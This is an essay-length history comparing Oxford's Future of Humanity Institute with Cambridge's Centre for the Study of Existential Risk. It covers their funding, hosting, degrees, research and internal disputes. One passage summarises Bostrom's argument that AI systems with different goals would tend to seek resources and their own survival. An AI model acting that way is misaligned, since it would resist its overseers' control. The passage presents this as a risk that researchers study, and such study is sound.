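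CSER probably needed its university for more things than FHI did, including help with raising money. This made it weaker in some ways, since Cambridge could withdraw support without announcing a freeze. But a small centre makes less work for its university, and one that cannot rely on a single rich donor has reason to stay on good terms with the people around it. This explanation is plausible, but CSER's accounts are not public in enough detail to test it.

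### Paying around the Faculty

By the end of 2020 FHI's allies had a way to support it without going through the university. The Charity Commission's register entry for England and Wales, *Future of Humanity Foundation*, describes an educational charity meant to support both FHI and other projects on humanity's long-term survival. It became a company on 25 March 2020 and a registered charity that November. Bostrom chaired it. The other trustees were Tallinn; Tanya Singh, from FHI's operations staff; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California; and Nick Beckstead, who had handled Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant.

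The Foundation could make grants, provide services and sponsor research. It may have been a response to the freeze, since the two began in the same year, but the month in which the freeze began is not public, so the plan may have come first. The Foundation stayed small. In the year to March 2022, the only one for which the Charity Commission shows accounts, it took in about £270,000 and spent about £73,000. By the summer of 2025 its next accounts were more than 18 months overdue.

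Open Philanthropy also sent money through the Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that houses several effective altruist projects. The $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations went this way, and Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates it to November 2021. The site's *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* records £1.5 million in December 2022 for the offices that FHI shared with like-minded organisations. This entry is marked as having failed the site's source check, so it needs some caution.

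These arrangements could pay for desks, administrators and perhaps research done elsewhere, but they could not get anyone an Oxford contract. The AI governance team got round this by leaving the university. Donors who cared about the research could keep funding it after it left Oxford, which was good for the field. But this also meant that FHI's money did less to tie its best teams to the university, and that the university had less to lose if they left.

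### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. According to the EA Forum, its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022, gave away around $100 million, and shut that November when the exchange collapsed. Beckstead helped run the fund, so FHI had a close connection to it.

Neither centre seems to have received much from the FTX Future Fund. Among 80 of the grants that the Fund made public, the only one that mentions either centre gave $7,500 to a student, Maxwell Tabarrok, to spend a summer at FHI. Another gave $380,000 to Gabriel Recchia at the University of Cambridge for work on language models, but it does not mention CSER. The Fund may have made other grants that it did not announce. But the ban on fundraising would have obstructed a large gift to FHI through the university. The ban may therefore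 have spared Oxford a claim from FTX's creditors, even if FTX's collapse harmed the reputation of FHI's friends.

It is harder to rule out that the Future of Humanity Foundation received money from the Future Fund. The Foundation was outside the freeze and shared a trustee with the Fund. Its only published accounts end on 31 March 2022, a few weeks after the Fund opened, and the accounts that would cover the rest of the Fund's short existence are overdue.

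## How was each centre built into its university?

FHI was always part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, although by the end of the 2010s most of its researchers were not philosophers. CSER seems never to have belonged to a single subject. Its early links at Cambridge were with an interdisciplinary research centre, and it has been part of an interdisciplinary institute since 2023. These arrangements affected whom each centre could hire and who inside the university had a reason to defend it.

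### FHI in the Faculty of Philosophy

The Faculty of Philosophy suited FHI at first because Bostrom already worked there and his small team mostly studied the ethics of human enhancement, which other philosophers could recognise as part of their subject. Sandberg writes that FHI and the Uehiro Centre agreed that even the more futuristic topics fell within practical ethics.

FHI's research then moved away from philosophy. The institute hired people to work on machine learning, biosecurity and AI governance, and according to Ough it came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. He also writes that it grew larger than the Faculty. His comparison almost certainly leaves out the many Oxford philosophers who hold college posts, but 40 people on short grants must still have produced a large share of the Faculty's paperwork.

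This made hiring awkward. The Faculty members on FHI's appointment panels could judge a philosopher's papers for themselves, but they presumably had to judge an epidemiologist or a programmer mostly by degrees and previous employers. Sandberg makes a similar complaint. He writes that in practice FHI could hire only people with conventional academic careers, typically postdoctoral researchers from elite universities, and that this sometimes blocked it from hiring people from under-represented groups.

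Senior people from other subjects were even harder to recruit, and Sandberg calls such appointments "nearly impossible to arrange". An established economist or biologist usually wants colleagues in the same field, students and a route to promotion, and a philosophy faculty can offer none of these. Allan Dafoe, who worked in international relations, was an exception, but FHI could not count on finding many like him. FHI also had to fit every new employee into Oxford's pay scales, however much its donors were willing to spend.

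The Faculty had reasons for working as it did, since a department that teaches a degree has to cover the same subjects every year, and a lecturer it appoints in a hurry may stay for decades. Bostrom complained to Ough that the Faculty thought of a post as something to refill every 40 years with another teacher of ancient philosophy, whereas FHI designed its research agenda to change.

FHI's staff did not teach, so the Faculty's philosophers had few occasions to work with them. Because so few contracts were extended, a lecturer who got to know someone at FHI could expect that person to leave within two or three years. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another Oxford department had the impression that the philosophers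 thought little of FHI.

FHI had friends elsewhere in Oxford, since it paid for doctoral students in many other subjects. But their goodwill may have helped it little, because the students belonged to their own departments, which had no say in whether FHI's host, Philosophy, renewed an FHI contract.

In 2018 Bostrom wrote a poem praising Oxford as a home for FHI, because the university's general slowness leaves "spaces and hiding places" for odd things to grow. FHI had benefited from this when it was a group of four in an ugly office block, but by 2018 it was too large and too rich to go unnoticed.

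### Trajan House

FHI's first home, Littlegate House, was in the centre of Oxford, across the street from Pembroke College. Several other small university centres had rooms there. In 2021, FHI moved to Trajan House, on the outskirts of the city. Its new neighbours were the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, and several nonprofits with similar aims.

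The move made intellectual sense because Toby Ord, a senior FHI researcher, had helped to found effective altruism, and much of the movement had come to share FHI's view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. But FHI now shared a building with many organisations that did not answer to the university. Ough reports that the building had a nap room that university employees, including FHI's staff, could not use. The new offices were not much bigger than the old ones, unopened boxes stood in them for months, and senior researchers came in less often.

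The Faculty's hiring freeze was already in force when FHI moved into Trajan House, so the move did not cause the trouble between them, but it may have made a reconciliation less likely. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford and its philosophers had rarely shown much interest in the movement, and put this down to personal grudges. This is the opinion of one unnamed person on the movement's side, but if it is even partly right, sharing a building with the movement's main charity was unlikely to help FHI win over the philosophers. But FHI's previous building, Littlegate House, was not the Faculty's own either, so its staff may not have met many philosophers there.

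### Could FHI have changed hosts?

FHI's senior staff looked for another place in the university. They discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, which govern themselves and employ their own academics, and talked to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. They also considered leaving Oxford altogether, but people valued the connection to the university. None of these plans worked. Ough reports that FHI's staff suspected Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, but does not confirm that it did.

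Physics would have been another single-subject host, no closer to most of FHI's research. But physicists are used to large grants and researchers on short contracts, so the administrative side might have gone better. FHI's timing was bad in any case, because an institute in dispute with its host, under a freeze and losing staff, does not appeal to other departments. In 2015, with a bestseller out and large grants on the way, FHI would have been in a much stronger position to choose a host.

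### CSER's hosts before 2023

CSER's first connection inside Cambridge was with CRASSH, the university's humanities research centre. CRASSH's *About CSER* describes CSER as one of its associated projects and centres. The link goes back at least to 2015, and CRASSH also published the staff profile of CSER's first executive director, so CRASSH probably hosted CSER in its early years. It is unclear who decided that, when, or which part of the university held CSER's grants between 2012 and 2015, though there was little grant money before the first researchers arrived.

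If CRASSH was the host, CSER had an easier start than FHI. CRASSH brings together people from different departments and has no single discipline to teach or protect, so nobody there had a particular reason to object that a volcanologist or a computer scientist was not a philosopher. The evidence for this is thin, though, and there may have been difficulties that nobody wrote about.

CSER also had to explain itself to senior professors more often than FHI did. Its spring 2019 report to its Management Board listed a book, seven papers in journals such as *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a special issue, and advice to American, UN and EU bodies (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2019). The highlights included the announcement that the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta would lead a UK government review of the economics of biodiversity. A professor in any department could follow such a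 list and see familiar colleagues in it, which was not true of Bostrom's whiteboard score at FHI.

CSER's most useful move in these years may have been helping to create a second centre alongside it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced that the Leverhulme Foundation would fund a new Cambridge centre on the future of artificial intelligence, based on a proposal CSER and CRASSH had developed together. The new centre was to be independent but collaborate extensively with CSER.

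The Leverhulme Centre stayed inside Cambridge, whereas FHI's AI governance team left Oxford when it became independent. Both offshoots did well, but only Cambridge's added to the number of people inside the university who worked on related questions and had some reason to want CSER there. The aim in 2015 was to get a large grant for AI research, and CSER probably did not plan the new centre as a way to protect itself. FHI was also involved in the centre's work.

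### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity on 21 November 2023, about five months before FHI closed. It combined CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The institute's first director was Stephen Cave, a philosopher who had run the Leverhulme Centre.

The announcements of the Institute for Technology and Humanity differ over whose idea it was. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the university brought the three centres together, and Deborah Prentice, the Vice-Chancellor, praised the result. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) calls CSER "one of the founding centres behind" the Institute. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI said only that it had "moved homes within the University".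 Most likely the centres' heads worked out a plan with the university's managers, who then approved it. It is unclear which committee made the formal decision.

The change seems to have made little difference to the research at first. The Institute for Technology and Humanity called itself "a home for the three centres as they continue work in their respective areas" in its launch notice. None of the launch announcements promised new posts or money for CSER in particular.

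The larger change was in who controlled administration. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from June, describes a manager who looks after the budgets, recruitment, space and grants of the whole Institute, which spends about £6 million a year. The manager works with the Institute's co-directors and reports to the Deputy Secretary of the School of Arts and Humanities. An office that exists to serve research centres therefore handles CSER's contracts and accounts. At Oxford, the Faculty's administrators handled FHI's grants alongside the ordinary business of a teaching department.

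CSER is also too small to strain its host as FHI's growth strained the Faculty of Philosophy. If it still spends roughly £1 million a year, as its staff numbers in early 2025 suggest, it accounts for about a sixth of the Institute's spending. But the arrangement gives CSER less control over its own affairs. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists two co-directors, Cave and Anna Korhonen, who also direct the other two centres. Amadae, who directs CSER, is not one of them. If the Institute ever has to choose which posts to keep, two people from centres devoted to AI will be leading it.

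The same list also gives Amadae the title Professor of International and Global History. This may be a mistake left over from her predecessor, Matthew Connelly, who was a historian in that field, whereas Amadae is a political scientist. If the title is correct, it might mean that she has a post with Cambridge's historians, which would give CSER another link to the university.

### How teaching could protect a centre

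A grant-funded centre relies on its university for rooms, contracts and administrators, and offers prestige in return. Sandberg's diagnosis of FHI was that a centre's incentives have to match its host's, and both sides have to recognise that they do. Offering a degree is one way to align those incentives.

Students pay fees every year, and they make a centre slower and more embarrassing to close, because a university that admits people to a course has to see them through it. They also need teachers, which is an argument for lectureships that outlast any one project. If other departments provide supervisors and elective courses, people there will notice when the centre is in danger. Universities can still close a teaching centre, just as they close degrees, but they have to do more than wait for the contracts to run out.

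FHI had none of this protection. A master's degree would probably have made it more secure, but would also have brought the lectures, marking and committees that Bostrom wanted to spare his researchers.

By October 2026 CSER had only begun to be built into its university. When FHI closed in April 2024, the two centres looked much more alike.

| | FHI, April 2024 | CSER, April 2024 | CSER, October 2026 |
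|---|---|---|---|
| Host unit | Faculty of Philosophy | Institute for Technology and Humanity, five months old | The same |
| Degree of its own | None | None | Master's since October 2025 |
| Lectureships in its subject | None | None yet advertised | Two filled and a third advertised, all fixed-term |
| Doctoral students | In other departments | Unclear | Own doctorate from October 2027 |

CSER's degree came too late to explain why the centre was still open in April 2024. At most, the prospect of a degree could have helped, if Cambridge's managers already knew that one was coming. The university's November 2023 announcement mentions plans for further master's and doctoral programmes at the Institute, but on the ethics of technology and on robotics. Work on the CSER degree had probably begun by early 2024, since few universities can approve a new master's in weeks. Any claim that the plan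 made Cambridge more patient with CSER would be a guess.

Teaching at the Leverhulme Centre is a better explanation, because it began earlier. Varsity's *University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* described a two-year, part-time course for working professionals, which would take its first students in October 2021. By 2023 the Leverhulme Centre had added a second master's degree, and the first was attracting people from technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service. This may have helped persuade Cambridge to build an institute around the three centres, but it cannot explain how CSER lasted its first nine years.

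### The master's degree

The degree is an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. An MPhil at Cambridge is usually a one-year master's, and this one lasts nine months full-time or 21 months part-time. The university opened applications on 4 September 2024 for a course starting on 1 October 2025.

Students could apply to the course two months before CSER interviewed candidates for the two assistant professorships that would lead it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2024) first advertised the posts on 17 July 2024, three months after FHI closed, and gave applicants 12 days. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024) advertised them again on 18 September under the same reference number, apparently because the first round had not filled them.

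According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the two posts are now held by Charlotte Hammer, who studies infectious diseases and health security, and Alexandru Marcoci, who works on how AI affects social and democratic institutions. Neither specialises in the philosophy of existential risk, and both could plausibly have worked in an ordinary department such as public health or politics. This may make CSER easier for the rest of Cambridge to understand.

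Most of the course is conventional. According to the University of Cambridge, students attend at least 48 hours of seminars, split equally between two core modules and four electives based on staff research interests. They spend another eight hours on methods for thinking about the future. A dissertation of up to 12,000 words counts for half the mark, two essays count for 20% each, and a shorter essay and a presentation make up the rest.

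Each student also gets ten hours of individual supervision, so a class of 20 would need 200 hours from people who know about subjects as far apart as pandemics and nuclear weapons. CSER therefore invited academics elsewhere in Cambridge to supervise dissertations, in *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*, which it sent out shortly before the first term. A degree could win a centre allies in this way, though supervising one dissertation a year is a weak tie, and it is unclear how many people volunteered.

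The invitation also mentions a "market viability assessment", in which CSER found no similar course anywhere else. This sounds like the business case a university asks for before it approves a degree. Having no competitors helps with recruiting if students want such a course, but it could also mean that few of them do.

The number of students and the fee are unclear. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) calls the MPhil "popular", but it is a job advertisement meant to attract applicants. Students can compete for funding in the university's ordinary rounds, including Gates Cambridge scholarships for those from outside the UK. CSER does not seem to have scholarships reserved for the degree.

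In 2024 Cambridge advertised the two assistant professorships at £45,585 to £57,696 each. Assuming pensions and taxes add another 30%, the pair would cost between about £119,000 and £150,000 a year. Assuming CSER received £15,000 of each student's fee, eight to ten students would cover this, though the university may keep much more of the fee than this assumes. Fees from a class of ordinary size could plausibly cover the cost of its teachers, and would be a steadier income than anything FHI had.

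The University of Cambridge has since announced a doctorate in Global Risk and Resilience. Applications opened on 9 September 2026, and the first students will start in October 2027. CSER will then be able to train researchers in its own subject from MPhil to doctorate. Until now, the university has told MPhil students who wanted to do a doctorate to apply to a relevant faculty. FHI had money for doctoral scholarships but never had its own doctorate.

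### Short contracts at Cambridge

CSER's staff are not much more secure than FHI's were. Cambridge had funding for the first two assistant professorships for four years "in the first instance". In December 2025 it advertised a third, to start by September 2026, with funding for three years. CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* also advertised a temporary job, for a researcher on environmental risks, and research associates of various grades make up much of the CSER membership list kept by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. FHI used short contracts partly to test people, whereas CSER's seem to be short because its funding is time-limited.

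An established post, which a university commits to keep filling, would be much stronger evidence that Cambridge intends to keep CSER, but none of CSER's advertised academic jobs is one. The Institute's manager, though, has a permanent contract. The Institute therefore looks more secure than most of its researchers, and it could survive a decision to let CSER shrink.

None of CSER's or Cambridge's notices mentions a quarrel between the centre and its hosts, though they probably would not mention one even if there had been one. The closest thing to a public complaint is Ó hÉigeartaigh's frustration with his board, and he describes nothing like a hiring freeze.

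Cambridge will soon have to show how committed it is. The money for all three assistant professorships, which lasts four years from 2025 or three years from 2026, is due to run out in about 2029. A student who starts the new doctorate in October 2027 will normally need at least three years to finish it, and would still be writing a thesis in 2030. Unless someone has found new money for the lecturers by then, Cambridge will have very few people to teach its degree in global risk.

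## How did their research differ, and did the difference matter?

FHI moved from one neglected subject to the next, and people remember it mostly for large and strange ideas. CSER has spread a smaller staff across several kinds of danger and put more of its effort into policy and into how to study such dangers. Nearly all of CSER's subjects already had a department at Cambridge, while some of FHI's had no obvious department anywhere, which probably made CSER easier for other academics to value. But the difference was smaller than this suggests, because FHI also published widely in ordinary journals and advised governments.

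### What FHI worked on

In its early years FHI mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, especially of ways to improve memory and thinking. By about 2010, according to Sandberg, its staff had decided that this would matter less in the coming years than global catastrophes and artificial intelligence. FHI gave up the subject even though academics and the public were still interested in it and FHI could easily have kept publishing on it. From 2016 its website listed three tests for a research question: it had to be critically important for humanity's future, other people had to be neglecting it, and FHI's researchers needed some idea of how to answer it.

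Much of the work on existential risk tried to put numbers on things that seem unmeasurable. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to estimate how often natural hazards could wipe out humanity. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in any given year, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. But our survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to do the calculation if humanity had died out early. FHI's researchers had studied this bias for years and called one version of it the "anthropic shadow". Sandberg thinks the 2019 paper made a strong case that the dangers people create now exceed the natural ones.

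An earlier paper, which Ord and Sandberg wrote with Rafaela Hillerbrand in 2010, dealt with how far to trust a very small estimate of risk. Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle accelerator has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. The calculation may contain a mistake. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that it does, and a one in 10,000 chance of disaster in that case, the total risk is

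(1/1,000 × 1/10,000) + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

or about 100 times the physicists' figure. These numbers are only an illustration, but the three authors applied the same reasoning to real safety assessments of accelerators and found them somewhat flawed.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relies heavily on two ideas that he and his colleagues also set out in journals. One is that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so intelligence would not guarantee good behaviour. The other is that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. A machine with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore be dangerous unless its designers took care to prevent this. FHI's work on AI later became more practical. According to Ough, the researcher Owain Evans and two FHI research scholars helped create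 a test that major developers still use to check whether AI systems answer truthfully.

FHI also studied the very far future, which few other academics did. This work began with "Astronomical Waste", a paper Bostrom published in 2003, before FHI opened. It argues that, for anyone who simply adds up wellbeing across all future people, safety matters much more than settling space quickly. The universe has enough energy and matter to support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay is a loss, but a delay loses only a tiny fraction of what the universe could support, whereas extinction loses all of it. Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler later studied why nobody has found any aliens, and argued that scientists know so little about how often life and intelligence arise that an almost empty universe should not be surprising. The *Sun* reported a related theory, that advanced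 aliens might be dormant until a better time for computing, as a story about hibernating robots.

The same institute also did practical research on COVID-19. Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated in *Science* how well different government measures had worked against the virus, and Sandberg calls their paper one of the ten most widely referenced in the journal's history. He can hardly mean academic citations, since *Science* has published papers with tens of thousands of them, but he may be counting mentions in the news and online. Whatever he meant, the paper was a great success by ordinary academic standards.

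### What CSER works on

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported four research areas in 2019, including biological risks, environmental risks and AI, and its *About us* page lists almost the same ones. Nuclear weapons have become more prominent since Amadae arrived, but CSER does not seem to have dropped a main subject the way FHI dropped enhancement.

FHI shared the worry behind some of this work. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes an early CSER project on the danger that new technologies could put the power to do catastrophic harm into very few hands. Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that there may be a level of technology at which civilisations almost certainly suffer devastation unless they achieve the right kind of global coordination. Both start from the fear that technology is outpacing the institutions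 that control it. Bostrom used it to build a general theory about civilisations. CSER's project, which sounds much more like an ordinary grant proposal, was meant to lead the scientific community in studying the risks.

"Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks", a paper by Shahar Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rees and three others, is a good example of CSER's approach. It proposes sorting disasters by which critical systems fail, how the harm spreads around the world and why people fail to prevent or limit it. For example, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could both darken the sky and ruin harvests, so the same emergency food supplies might help in either case. Volcanologists, agronomists and lawyers can all contribute to this kind of work without accepting a theory about the value of the far future.

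CSER has also criticised the field's methods. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), by Thomas Rowe and the CSER philosopher S. J. Beard, reviewed how researchers estimate the probability of events that could contribute to existential risk and suggested four improvements. Beard and colleagues then collected such estimates from across the literature for *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*. They compared the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with few resources, and usefulness of the results to policymakers. No method was best on every criterion, but they found that people in the field often repeated figures from badly executed versions of a method when better ones existed.

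That finding mattered to FHI, whose researchers produced some of the most quoted numbers in the field. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, his own judgement after weighing the evidence. When Beard's team reprinted *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, they pointed readers to other chapters in the same volume on alternative methods. These included Delphi exercises, in which experts typically give estimates anonymously, see the rest of the group's answers and then revise their own.

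CSER's policy work in 2019 was mostly the kind that many university centres do. Catherine Rhodes, then its executive director, sent Parliament written evidence on the international governance of biosecurity. An informal group of MPs and peers interested in future generations held meetings on swarms of military drones and on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air. CSER reported these meetings as part of its continuing engagement with politicians on "long-termism", the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. So CSER was still promoting FHI's central moral idea in 2019, but through topics familiar to MPs.

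### Academic recognition

The contrast Bowerman drew for Ough, between a Faculty that prized well-cited papers and an institute that prized useful ideas, explains a lot about how the two irritated each other. But FHI also published plenty of journal papers, including in philosophy. In 2015, for example, Ord published a paper in *Ethics*, one of the leading journals in moral philosophy, on "moral trade", in which people with different moral priorities each do something for the other's cause and both get a better outcome by their own standards.

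The trouble was that most of FHI's best-known work would have impressed some other department more.

| FHI work | Where it appeared | Who would value it most |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trade (2015) | *Ethics* | Philosophers |
| Errors in estimates of tiny risks (2010) | *Journal of Risk Research* | Risk analysts |
| Natural extinction rate (2019) | *Scientific Reports* | Biologists |
| Government measures against COVID-19 (2021) | *Science* | Epidemiologists |
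| The apparent absence of aliens (2018) | Preprint | Astronomers |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Bestselling book | AI researchers and the public |

A philosophy faculty gets limited benefit from an epidemiology paper, however good it is. Britain's periodic assessment of university research, which affects how much public money each university receives, also sorts most work by subject. But it gives credit for influence outside academia, and FHI had a great deal of that, so the Faculty could have made more of FHI than it apparently did.

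After FHI closed, its supporters and critics argued online about the value of its research. One supporter claimed that history would forget most academic philosophy but might remember FHI's, so the institute would eventually have brought Oxford more prestige than it gained from the university. A sceptic replied that FHI's admirers kept returning to a handful of papers, which a philosophy faculty would consider too few for almost two decades of work. Both could be right, since the faculty was judging the work by its own discipline's standards and the supporter was guessing at its reputation in a century's time.

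CSER's output is just as scattered across disciplines, and includes papers on biosecurity, climate, AI and risk analysis. From the outside, this seems to have done it less harm, probably because its hosts were interdisciplinary too. CSER's researchers have also earned some conventional recognition. According to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Beard became a New Generation Thinker, under a scheme in which the BBC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder, choose early-career academics to present their work to a wider audience. The honour is small, but a head of a humanities department would recognise it.

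FHI probably had more policy influence than CSER, so influence does not explain why CSER outlasted it. Sandberg names eight FHI staff who were invited to speak to the UK Parliament. Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015, Ord contributed to the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*, and Boris Johnson quoted *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly in 2021 as prime minister. Researchers from the two centres sometimes did policy work together. Ord's co-authors on *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, included Jess Whittlestone, who was working at CSER that year. A minister mentioned the report favourably in a speech. The Faculty's freeze was already in force by then, and there is no sign that praise from ministers made the Faculty more willing to lift it.

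The difference in research probably mattered mainly because of where each institute was housed. FHI's publications would have looked impressive in an interdisciplinary school, and CSER's might well have looked as foreign in a philosophy faculty as FHI's did. But a few of FHI's interests, such as aliens and the settlement of space, would have seemed odd almost anywhere, and its staff were proud of working on subjects before they became respectable. Sandberg writes that many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision" and later entered ordinary debate. It is hard to say how much that early derision still hurt FHI in 2020.

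### "Democratising Risk"

One of the harshest criticisms of this research was written jointly by a member of each centre. In *Democratising Risk*, published on 28 December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that the field's existing approaches were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger.

Cremer and Kemp's main target was what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they believed had dominated the field since its beginnings. As they summarised it in a later reprint (2024), this approach defines existential risk as the loss of a very large amount of future value, a definition that works only for people who are transhumanist, longtermist and broadly utilitarian, judging actions by how much total wellbeing results. Most people are none of these things. Someone who cares most about freedom, equality or virtue might think a peaceful world that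 never industrialised again was a perfectly good future, but on the techno-utopian view it could be a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Cremer and Kemp objected to a small group making that judgement on behalf of humanity, especially when its views suited elites who were helping to create the risks.

Cremer and Kemp also questioned the field's practical advice. Bostrom had proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. They asked why steering technology so precisely across the world should be any easier than simply banning the worst of it. They also worried that a few people who believe the whole future is at stake may justify almost any exceptional measure to themselves.

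Effective altruists argued about the paper at length on the movement's forum. One critic found it "poorly argued" because it took on too much at once and often cited a source where it needed an argument. The critic also complained that Cremer and Kemp ignored the standard defences of differential development and did not explain how a democracy could represent people who do not exist yet. The last point is serious, because future generations have the most to lose from extinction and cannot vote. But it does not justify the techno-utopian definition, because nobody knows whether future people would all be utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp seem right that researchers who speak for humanity should not build one contested moral theory into their field's basic term. They are less convincing on bans, which are also very hard to enforce worldwide.

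The argument about donors started with *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer's account of how the paper came about ("EA" is effective altruism). She wrote that she and Kemp had produced 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they picked because they expected them to be sceptical. According to Cremer, some senior scholars in the field had tried to stop them publishing, mostly because they feared that the paper would offend the movement's funders and that she, Kemp or their institutions would lose money. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

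Several grant-makers replied in the same discussion. One said the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another said that whoever had warned them about funders had not spoken for Open Philanthropy, and two offered to consider funding critical work. Cremer did not know whether the fears were justified. A later forum post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, repeated that senior figures had tried to prevent publication, but it relied on her account, so it is not independent evidence. It seems most likely that donors did not retaliate and that people censored themselves anyway. This can easily happen without threats in a field where a few donors pay most of the salaries.

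On the available figures, FHI was far more exposed to that problem than CSER because it relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its money. But Cremer did not say where the scholars who pressured her worked, so nobody can fairly blame either centre. Both authors published under their own names and affiliations, and there is no public evidence that Bostrom or anyone running CSER punished them.

The two institutes later treated the paper a little differently. In 2024 it became the second chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, alongside chapters by Beard, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rees (Cremer and Kemp). CSER's researchers were evidently happy to appear beside it. Sandberg left it out of his survey of FHI's work on existential risk that same year, though he included a paper by an intern. He was choosing works he thought worth mentioning, and may not have thought highly of it. This is slight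 evidence that CSER was more comfortable with dissent about the field's foundations. FHI also tolerated unpopular opinions, and Sandberg describes a culture that gave little weight to credentials or mainstream acceptance. Someone at FHI could probably have defended almost any idea about the far future, but might have felt more alone arguing that the whole approach was undemocratic.

### Did CSER trade independence for acceptance?

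Oliver Habryka made the opposite complaint about Cambridge. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of a blog FHI helped to start in 2006, so his community owes a lot to the institute. In an online discussion after FHI closed in 2024, he praised Bostrom for keeping it intellectually independent under pressure from the university. Other organisations in FHI's position, he wrote, had become "a hollow shell of political correctness and vapid ideas". The context made clear that he meant CSER and its sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He later said that the two had done more harm than good and that he wished they did not exist.

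He gave no examples. When others objected, he said a full explanation would run to dozens of pages and offered to talk privately. He also pointed to criticism he had written years before as a decent starting point, though he had since changed his mind about parts of it.

The earlier criticism was probably his write-up of a 2019 grant, and it concerned the Leverhulme Centre much more than CSER. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), an effective altruist fund that Habryka helped to manage, gave the Leverhulme Centre $75,080 to employ Jess Whittlestone for a year. She planned to study how short-term AI policy could affect the long term, and spend about 30% of her time learning the technical side of machine learning. Habryka wrote that he might not have made the grant on his own. His colleagues trusted Whittlestone's judgement but were more hesitant about the Leverhulme Centre's work. He liked part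 of one of her papers, which identified specific conflicts between commonly recited AI ethics principles, such as the conflict between personalised services and social solidarity. But he thought much of what people call AI ethics came from concern for reputation and politics.

His comments on the Leverhulme Centre grew longer than his comments on Whittlestone, so he moved them to an addendum, where he discussed a paper by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Whittlestone replied that there were probably fundamental differences of approach, but that a lot might come down to misunderstanding, and that both Cambridge centres could do more to explain their priorities. Another participant thought the real disagreement was over whether AI policy mainly needs new concepts. A paper that helps existing camps cooperate will look empty if new concepts are the main need, but may be quite useful if they aren't.

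That partly explains Habryka's preference for FHI. In the same set of write-ups he said he had a lot of trust in Bostrom and several other FHI researchers, but was not very excited about the AI governance team, which was then still part of FHI. So he was lukewarm about policy research even at Oxford, under the director whose independence he admired. He probably objected partly to a type of research, and took a difference in taste for a loss of integrity. His fund did support some of CSER's work. In 2021 it paid $6,917 for a research assistant to help Whittlestone and Avin draw lessons from COVID-19. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) called this a timely grant for an ambitious project.

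Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Habryka had treated three separate things as one: keeping one's intellectual vision, following the host's administrative procedures, and maintaining good relations with its officials. He agreed that independence is hard to maintain and that Bostrom had sometimes suffered for it. But in his experience, most of FHI's fights with the Faculty had little to do with ideas, and he thought a centre that wants to do strange research should be easy to deal with in other ways. He denied that CSER and the Leverhulme Centre had been bad for the world. After talking privately with other people from FHI, Habryka said he had more sympathy for the view that the university's side was missing from the story, but he did not withdraw his opinion of the Cambridge centres.

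Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction is convincing up to a point, because administrative procedures don't determine what researchers think about extinction. But it answers the charge against him better than the charge against CSER, since he shared control of the centre's direction with a board, and a board can compromise a centre's independence even when its paperwork is in order.

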